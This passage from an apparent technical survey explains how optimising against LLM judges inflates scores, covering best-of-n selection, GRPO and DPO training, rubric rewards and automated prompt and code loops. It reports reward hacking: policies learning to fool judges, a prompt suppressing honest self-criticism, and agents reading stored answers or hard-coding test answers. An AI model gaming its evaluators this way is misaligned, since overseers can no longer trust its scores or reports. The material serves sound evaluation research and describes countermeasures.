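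Picking the highest score favours answers that the judge happened to overrate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect, called the winner's curse, with an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. Choosing the highest scorer is still right in this example, but reporting its score as the quality achieved would be a mistake.

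The same bias affects loops that try a change and keep it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how it distorts the measured effects of the changes that are kept. Suppose an edit makes a prompt 5 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement 16 percent of the time, and when it does, it will seem about 2.6 points better on average. If a loop tests four such edits with independent errors, there is an even chance that at least one will raise the measured score.

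Hu and Tang tested this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Simple rules marked the answers, with no LLM judge, so the exaggeration came entirely from the limited number of questions.

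The problem was worse when there was little left to improve. Starting from a good prompt, loops with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. On fresh questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. Similarly, when GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, started from its own best result and used 16 questions, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

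A developer can correct the reported gain by scoring the first and last prompts on questions that the loop never used. In Hu and Tang's tests, 64 such questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If an LLM judge does the scoring, new questions remove only the exaggeration that comes from luck. The judge will still overrate the same kinds of answer, so detecting the exaggeration that comes from its bias requires human labels or some other independent check.

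### How many candidates to draw

In the rare-flaw example, quality peaks at about 13 candidates. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their analysis allows at most one turning point, though a judge with several flaws of different rarity could presumably produce more. If a developer has a sample of answers with both judge scores and reliable human labels, they can estimate quality for different values of n and stop near the peak. The judge's scores alone can't show where the peak is, because the highest score in the set never falls as candidates are added.

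Another option, soft best-of-n, relies less on the single highest score. It picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing an answer with score s is proportional to e^(λs), so λ = 0 makes every answer equally likely and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a robot-control test with 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

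The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that a scorer is less reliable on answers unlike those it has seen. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as candidates were added. However, it risks marking down very good answers because they are unusual. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a variant that provably prevents the decline in quality, but warns that it may be too cautious in practice.

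When a developer trains a scorer on preferences, the amount of training data also limits how far selection can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study from MIT, derive an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how far selection may shift the model's output away from its usual distribution. For best-of-n, K is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for 4 candidates and 3.6 for 100.

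Both parts of the limit come from the same fact about bell curves: the best of m draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Here m is n for the candidates and at most 2M for the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this simplified model, the scorer has no information about any others. Once the data is the tighter limit, extra candidates can't raise the maximum gain, and they give the scorer more chances to pick an answer it overrates. The number of candidates worth drawing therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

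The gain itself grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range by training small scorers on the preferences of a much larger reward model, which stood in for people. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gain at each data size closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted about as well in some tests.

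The pattern held despite a lot of random noise. In one version, the researchers made the preferences unreliable, especially between answers of similar quality, which reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The scorers' gains still followed much the same curve as the data grew. But the reversals were random, so they didn't favour any particular style of answer as a systematic error would.

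## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts?

Training on a judge's verdicts makes a model better at winning that judge's approval. The answers often improve too, at least for a while. But training also changes which answers the model writes, so the judge is soon grading answers unlike those used to measure its agreement with people. In several recent experiments, the judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In others, experts or an answer key confirmed that the answers had improved, most clearly where the judge had a detailed rubric that the model couldn't see.

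### From a verdict to a weight update

GRPO, the training method described earlier, uses the judge's score as each answer's reward. It then calculates the answer's advantage, which compares that reward with those of the whole group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training adjusts the policy's weights so that each token (a word or part of a word) becomes slightly more likely in the same context if its answer had a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. A cap limits how much one update can change any token's probability.

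If the judge accepts five answers out of eight, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of 0.77 and each rejected one −1.29. A wrong answer among the five gets the same advantage as the four correct ones. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, so a rare answer that wins approval for a bad reason can have a large effect. GRPO also applies the same advantage to the whole answer, regardless of which part earned the approval. Over many answers, the effects of phrases that make no difference to the verdict tend to cancel out, but the effects of phrases that sway the judge accumulate.

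Other methods learn from pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge picks the better of two answers, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the other))

Both changes are relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference copy. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses throughout training.

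### Why the measured agreement rate stops applying

Developers often measure a judge's agreement on answers from models other than the one it will train. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can be misleading. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answers, labelled by a stronger reward model instead of people. One of the five, trained only on other models' answers, correctly ranked 76 percent of pairs of such answers, but only 59 percent of pairs written by the policy it was supposed to train.

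That drop occurred before training had changed the policy, and training can make it larger. The judge in the earlier example judges 99 percent of answers correctly but is always wrong when an answer contains a reassuring phrase. Suppose each round of training raises the odds that an answer contains the phrase by half. The phrase then appears in 37 percent of answers after 10 rounds and 82 percent after 15. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 99 percent to 63 percent after 10 rounds and 18 percent after 15.

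### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy on a small model's scores and scored its answers with the large model as well. As training went on, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

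The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take answers that the trained policy writes, divide each one's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curve fitted the large model's scores:

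true score = d × (α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero, and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). At first the α term dominates and quality rises. The score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β, so a policy has lost the whole gain once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

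Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality, since it only slows the rise. Either a few errors were enormous or training had pushed the policy towards kinds of answer that the reward model systematically overrated. Aouad and colleagues note that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Approval without accuracy

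The policies in that study improved before they got worse, but Zhou found a case in which the judge's approval rose and the answers did not get better. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. After two rounds of this self-play, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new questions against an answer key not used in training.

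The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct began at 0.21 and ended at 0.20. The gap between the two follows from the judge's error rates. It accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

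gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

Before training, the judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 4 percent of right ones, and the gap was 0.51. After training, it accepted about 91 percent of wrong answers, and the gap averaged 0.74. Even if the judge accepted every wrong answer, the gap would be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that makes few mistakes can therefore inflate its score only slightly in this way.

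The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou froze the original judge and tested it on wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The later answers that it wrongly accepted were shorter on average, so padding wasn't the cause. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed.

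The conditions were unusually bad, however. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to keep accuracy low. The judge was also poor from the start. The published error rates imply that its verdicts were right on about 48 percent of answers before training, well below 80 percent, and on 27 percent afterwards. When the model could reason step by step, 84 percent of its answers were right before training, and a single training run ended with a gap of only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers in that run, but wrong answers were so few that its verdicts would have matched the answer key about 91 percent of the time.

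Inflation did not occur in every run either. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, was both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges didn't help

Zhou tested an obvious remedy, requiring several different judges to agree, and most wrong answers still passed. Judges from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, graded the trained model's answers, and an answer counted as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel passed 65 percent of the wrong answers on average across three runs, and 55 percent in the best run.

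Much of that comes from the individual judges. In the best run, they accepted 91, 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers, so even if their errors were unrelated, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 47 percent of the time. Overlapping errors account for the rest. The overlap mattered more before training, when the panel accepted 44 percent of wrong answers but would have accepted 24 percent if the errors were unrelated.

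Zhou suggests that the overlap arises because all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. This weakness affects unanimous votes, majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour can never count against an answer. When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent. A larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also accepted more of them, rising from 56 to 85 percent.

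Panels can still be useful for deciding which verdicts to ignore. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that averaging several judges' scores trained a model no better than the best single judge did. They then gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. A model trained this way scored higher than one trained on any individual judge's scores, both on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. This method would still not filter out mistakes that all the judges share.

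### Committing to an answer first

Zhou had more success changing the judging procedure. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain still left a false-positive rate of 0.719. Making the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's reduced the rate to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the candidate's answer. Both figures come from the sample of 128 questions.

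The judge could solve 93 percent of these questions on its own. If its answer doesn't depend on the candidate's, the judge will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, which can happen at most about 7 percent of the time. A rate ten times higher means the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

Zhou also trained a policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each question without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's mathematical accuracy stayed essentially flat.

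The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that software can compare exactly. A research plan or a letter to a customer has no such answer. If the judge can already solve 93 percent of the questions, a developer might do better to use its answers directly.

### How much a better judge helps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges closer to the 80 percent level. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics questions. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered 12 pairings of trained model and judge, with two to four runs of each.

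Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one. To track false approvals, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it initially accepted 80 percent of right answers. The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy, which answered 33 percent of new questions correctly before training.

| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
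|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 74.0% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 1B | 75.9% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3B | 76.2% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen 3B | 84.4% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Better judges tended to come to accept a smaller share of the errors they had initially rejected. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's initial ability and this share was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. But even the best judge in the table didn't make the policy more accurate by the end of training. No pairing gained more than 4 points on average at any checkpoint, and the weakest judges made the policy much less accurate.

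At the start of training, the Qwen 7B judge accepted 80 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's right answers and 22 percent of its wrong ones, very close to the hypothetical judge used earlier, which is wrong one time in five. Late in training, it accepted 54 percent of wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy was 61 percent both before and after training. When Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward, this policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The policy therefore could have improved, but training on the judge's verdicts did not improve it. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the correct answers, which could be chance, so the judge may not be the reason it made no progress.

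A developer could easily have misread the training logs. Under the Qwen 7B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training questions rose from 23 to 47 percent. During training, a policy samples its words partly at random, which causes extra mistakes. A check at step 50 showed that the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already tended to give. When it always used its most likely words, its accuracy on fresh questions had barely changed.

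The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent mistakes. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy calculated all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question. The judges were small and answered yes or no without any reasoning, so current models would probably take longer to fool on school mathematics, though they could be similarly vulnerable on harder tasks.

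### More accurate judges, worse writers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), choosing the judge with the highest agreement rate usually turned out badly, although it is the natural policy if better judges are harder to fool. The study covered creative writing, which has no answer key. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes labelled as better. They used this "gold" judge to label further pairs, then trained smaller judges on those labels. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict straight away, and others reasoned first.

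The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when both kinds trained writers by online DPO, the gold judge preferred the writers trained by the judges that did not reason in seven of eight matched settings. At their best, those writers led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In three of the eight settings, the difference could have been due to chance. Similarly, within a single judge's training, a version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2 percent of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3 percent of the time.

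"Better" here means better according to the gold judge, which matched the vote-derived labels on only 79 percent of held-out pairs. A smaller judge that agrees with the gold judge 83 percent of the time would agree with the votes only about 69 percent of the time, if the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated. Votes are also a rough measure of good writing, and nobody checked the gold judge on stories written by the trained models. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated writer opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred those from writers trained by the less accurate judges in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

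Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seem to have found the opposite. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI reasoning model. Writers trained by judges that didn't reason eventually got near-perfect scores from those judges, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a rubric didn't prevent it. Writers trained by judges that reasoned got steadily higher gold scores. But the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these writers and found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of doing the task. That writer also beat a reference model in about 90 percent of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Superficial tricks unrelated to quality can raise a judge's scores, and a model can learn them in training without anyone intending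 it.

In both studies, the most successful training judges worked like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave its verdict straight away, and so did the judges that trained the highest-rated writers. In the other study, the gold judge reasoned, and the successful judges had learned from its written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without those examples were exploited much like judges that didn't reason. A likely explanation is that the successful judges shared the gold judge's weaknesses, so text that fooled one also fooled the other. Neither study tested this, and without human ratings neither can show which kind of judge trains better writers.

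### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good teacher

Razin and colleagues give another reason why the most accurate judge may not train the best model. Accuracy depends only on whether the judge puts answers in the right order, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A judge that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 gets the order right but gives the model almost no reason to prefer one answer to another. A judge that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 gets one of the three pairs wrong but strongly discourages the worst answer.

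The spread of scores among the answers a policy is likely to write is called the reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the judge is. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, the same judge can be effective for training one model and ineffective for training another.

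The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward model than with ones that were right on only about 60 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

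Accuracy still matters because it helps determine whether a policy learns the right thing, while variance mainly affects how quickly it learns. With longer training, true quality under the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could fall. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a judge's scores, which should reduce the problem of low variance when the scores are close together but can't help when they are identical. The many ties that Zhang and colleagues found may be one reason their more accurate judgements didn't always produce better policies.

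### Rubric training that worked

The clearest successes come from judges that use a detailed rubric for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then used these criteria to judge the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy during training. On GPQA Diamond, the policy scored up to 7 percent higher in relative terms than one trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10. GPQA Diamond is marked against an answer key, so a judge's preference for a certain style could not inflate the result.

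On medical questions from HealthBench, the policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9 percent. The score rose to 31.7 percent when the judge could see a reference answer while rating, and to 35.9 percent when it used rubrics written from reference answers, slightly above the 34.8 percent with rubrics written by people. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the judge information that the policy lacks. These scores are less independent than the GPQA results because GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, although with criteria written by physicians.

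In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write research plans and asked people to check the result. For each goal, a language model extracted a ten-item rubric from a published paper, and the policy never saw the rubric. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It checked the plan against each rubric item and, for each one, against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The researchers penalised plans longer than 750 words because early experiments had produced ever longer ones.

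Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and gave it an average score of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. The plans improved even though individual LLM verdicts on such plans were unreliable. A panel of three frontier models had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' majority view.

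The plans also got worse in some ways. The experts preferred the trained model's plan only 44 percent of the time for clarity and 36 percent for feasibility. Signs of this appeared during training, when the judge's scores for cost and effort kept improving while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, got worse. After about 120 steps, the overall scores from the judge and Claude also began to diverge. Goel and colleagues used the trained model from step 100.

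Better rubrics seem to help too. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training with physician-edited rubrics produced a better medical model than training with the unedited drafts. The gains carried over to Arena-Hard, though that benchmark also relies on an LLM judge. *RAR^2* (2026) collected several verdicts on each rubric item and dropped the items whose verdicts were unreliable. This improved results on three benchmarks and brought the rewards closer to expert assessments.

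### Rubric training that went wrong

A rubric doesn't protect against a weak judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science questions with two different judges. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, initially agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical rubric items and 76 percent of science ones. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92 percent of both.

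Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With the weaker judge, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or one that only mentioned the right topic. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow.

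With the weaker judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score still improved at first, peaking at step 200, but it had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score continued to rise until the end of training. The weaker judge's early gain may explain how Gunjal and colleagues got good results from GPT-4o-mini. A judge with roughly 80 percent agreement can improve a model in a short training run, then make it worse if training continues.

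Even a strong judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. Frontier models preferred the policy trained by the stronger judge to the untrained model when they used the rubric, but not when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a more extreme case in medical consultations. Coverage of the rubric rose by 5 points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its original level. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care came after 2,000 characters of other text.

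These rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a policy could raise its score by adding material, with little penalty for burying the important part. Goel and colleagues' length limit and general guidelines discouraged this. When they removed the guidelines in a smaller experiment, the share of rubric items that Claude 4 Sonnet graded as satisfied fell from 29.7 to 19.8 percent. But the studies also differ in subject, judge and length of training, so it is hard to tell how much each precaution contributed.

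Stopping at the right time is difficult because the judge's score doesn't show when quality has peaked. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the score was highest at or near the end, even where quality had peaked much earlier. They propose a check that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria, and in every run it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the best panel score. However, the check can't reveal what the rubric omits. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to decide when to stop, but they note that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to use and would need human experts instead.

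## What happens when prompts or programs are improved against a judge with no one checking?

An unsupervised loop that rewrites prompts or code can raise its score without improving the work, as training can. In one production system, the pass rate rose from 23 to 80 percent because a new prompt used words the judge rewarded. Fixed checks and a protected test set catch some of these failures, but they miss errors the judge makes everywhere. Prompts are easier to read and correct than a model's weights, but this helps only if a person reviews them.

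### One round of prompt optimisation

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* used the prompt optimiser GEPA on several tasks, including a word game in which the model has to link two words with a short chain. Each neighbouring pair in the chain must belong to a common phrase, so "deep" can lead to "down" because of "deep down". The user also asks the model to list every reason a link might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole reply and decides whether the links are valid.

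One round of GEPA works as follows:

1. GEPA takes a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs the model with it on ten training tasks. The judge scores the replies.
2. A second, stronger model reads the prompt, the tasks, the replies and the scores, then writes a new prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same ten tasks and discards it if the average score hasn't risen.
4. If the score has risen, GEPA tests the new prompt on 50 validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
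5. The next round starts from a prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task. Prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen, but one early success can't take over the whole search.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. With only ten tasks, some edits will pass the third step by luck, as in the loops that Hu and Tang tested.

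The judge in the word game was more likely to reject a link if the reply admitted that the link was doubtful. One optimised prompt gave the model a ready-made critique that called every link valid, and told it never to "express doubt about your own answer". With this prompt, the model failed to criticise its work honestly in 92 percent of replies. The judge's average score was 0.63, while the true score was 0.24. The true score combines a verdict on the chain without its commentary and a check for honest self-criticism. In this run, the researchers had asked the second model to look for exploits and had shown it replies from a model already trained on the same score.

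### Three failures in production

Wahi's loops produced exploits that Wahi hadn't asked for. The loops ran for several months in 2026 on ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine covering legal and commercial documents and one covering code quality. All the models came from one family, and most results are from single runs.

In the compliance suites, the system had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. An LLM judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimisation loop arrived at a prompt that made the system open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. This wording raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at identifying problems. The original 23.1 percent may have been too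 low, because the judge also rejected sound explanations that lacked the phrase it rewarded.

The second failure began with a wrong label. Software that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules. One mislabelled contract lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The loop responded by deleting the tax rules from the prompt.

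The third failure occurred in a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the placeholder as the best version.

Suppose the reference ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.33. Rating every program 3 would lower the average error to 0.67, but would not show which program is better.

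A more accurate judge might have prevented the problem with standard terms. It wouldn't have corrected the label or the default rating, and a test of the judge's agreement with people could easily have missed both. The same is true of another failure in Wahi's early runs, in which agents with access to stored files found the expected answers. They scored 100 percent on six suites with that access, and between 35 and 89 percent without it.

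### Checks that outrank the judge

After several rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric brought little improvement, Wahi made the judge's verdicts advisory and gave fixed rules the final say. Before an LLM reviewer sees an edit, software rejects it if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (or five in an approved restructuring), tells the model to use outside tools, or breaks the required output format. The reviewer can't overrule a rejection. Edits that pass both stages must still pass the re-run of the training cases described earlier.

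Two other safeguards protect the test itself. The software sets aside a frozen test set at the start, reports only the overall pass rate on it, and never shows its cases to the models that propose and review edits. Wahi also adds a case whose reference answer no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score sets off an investigation. The idea came from a case that mistakenly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The only agents that passed it had found the stored answers.

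These checks use far fewer tokens than the testing. In a run on the largest suite, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, draft an edit and review it, and about 45 million to run the test cases.

In roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell when the cases were re-run | 6 |
| Edit told the model to use outside tools | 3 |
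| Too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| System passed the unpassable case | 1 |

The six edits in the first row had all passed the fixed checks and the LLM reviewer, but one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A reviewer that only reads an edit can't reliably predict its effect, so re-running the cases was essential.

The total of 13 still overstates how many disasters the automatic checks prevented. It includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere was caught only by a human audit. The two edits with too many examples may have been harmless, because the model that wrote them had been told it could add up to three. Wahi also didn't run the same loops without the safeguards for comparison.

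A more serious weakness is that an LLM judge still decides whether many of the cases pass, so the fixed rule that a pass rate must not fall is only as reliable as the judge. The preamble of standard terms raised the pass rate and could have satisfied all four software checks. It would probably have raised the score on a frozen test set too, since the same judge would have graded that set.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from the 100-case contract-editing suite. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only suite large enough to support a claim that the gains carried over to new cases. But re-running an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, so a gain of two is weak evidence. An LLM judge also graded both groups, so the result is better evidence that the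 gains didn't come from memorisation than that contract editing improved.

### Agents that rewrite programs

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised autoresearch, a loop in which an agent changes a program, runs an experiment to measure the result, keeps the change if the score improves and tries again. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small language model. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent.

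Such a loop often uses a calculated score instead of an LLM judge. This removes the judge's biases, but an agent can still exploit the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a task from a real product. The agents had to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited and splits the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

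In the first study, the agents worked on the same recordings that determined their score, and the error reports revealed the expected answers. Codex's average error score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But Codex's programs each contained 19 to 41 fixed verse numbers, many of them answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none.

The researchers then made four changes together. They held back 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the expected answers from the error reports, told the agents about the held-out test and isolated each run from the others. The memorised answers disappeared, but the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Codex's programs did better on the main task on the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although one of them mistook ordinary speech for recitation. The researchers had expected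 Codex's work to transfer badly.

The best program replaced the company's hand-built system. Its error score on held-out data was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old system. Much of that difference comes from one recording of ordinary speech that the old system failed to reject, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that 0.5, the old system's score would be 0.26, still about three times as high as the new program's.

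Both agents also noticed a probable mistake in the labels, which a person later confirmed. They reported it and declined to fit their programs to it. An agent that can question a label may therefore avoid the kind of damage in Wahi's tax-rule case, but relying on this is risky when nobody reads its reports.

### When autoresearch got stuck

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* tested a loop in which an agent, Claude Opus 4.7, looked for better ways to train a small language model with DPO. The score was how often the model agreed with GPT-4's preference labels on held-out pairs of answers, so it came indirectly from an LLM judge. Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in when humans are needed.

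The agent had 50 experiments, of which 45 ran, and took about eight hours. It barely raised its own score, from 46.4 percent with the default recipe to 49.2 percent with the final best. An untrained model scores 50 percent by definition. One experiment reached 50.8 percent, but the agent couldn't repeat the result.

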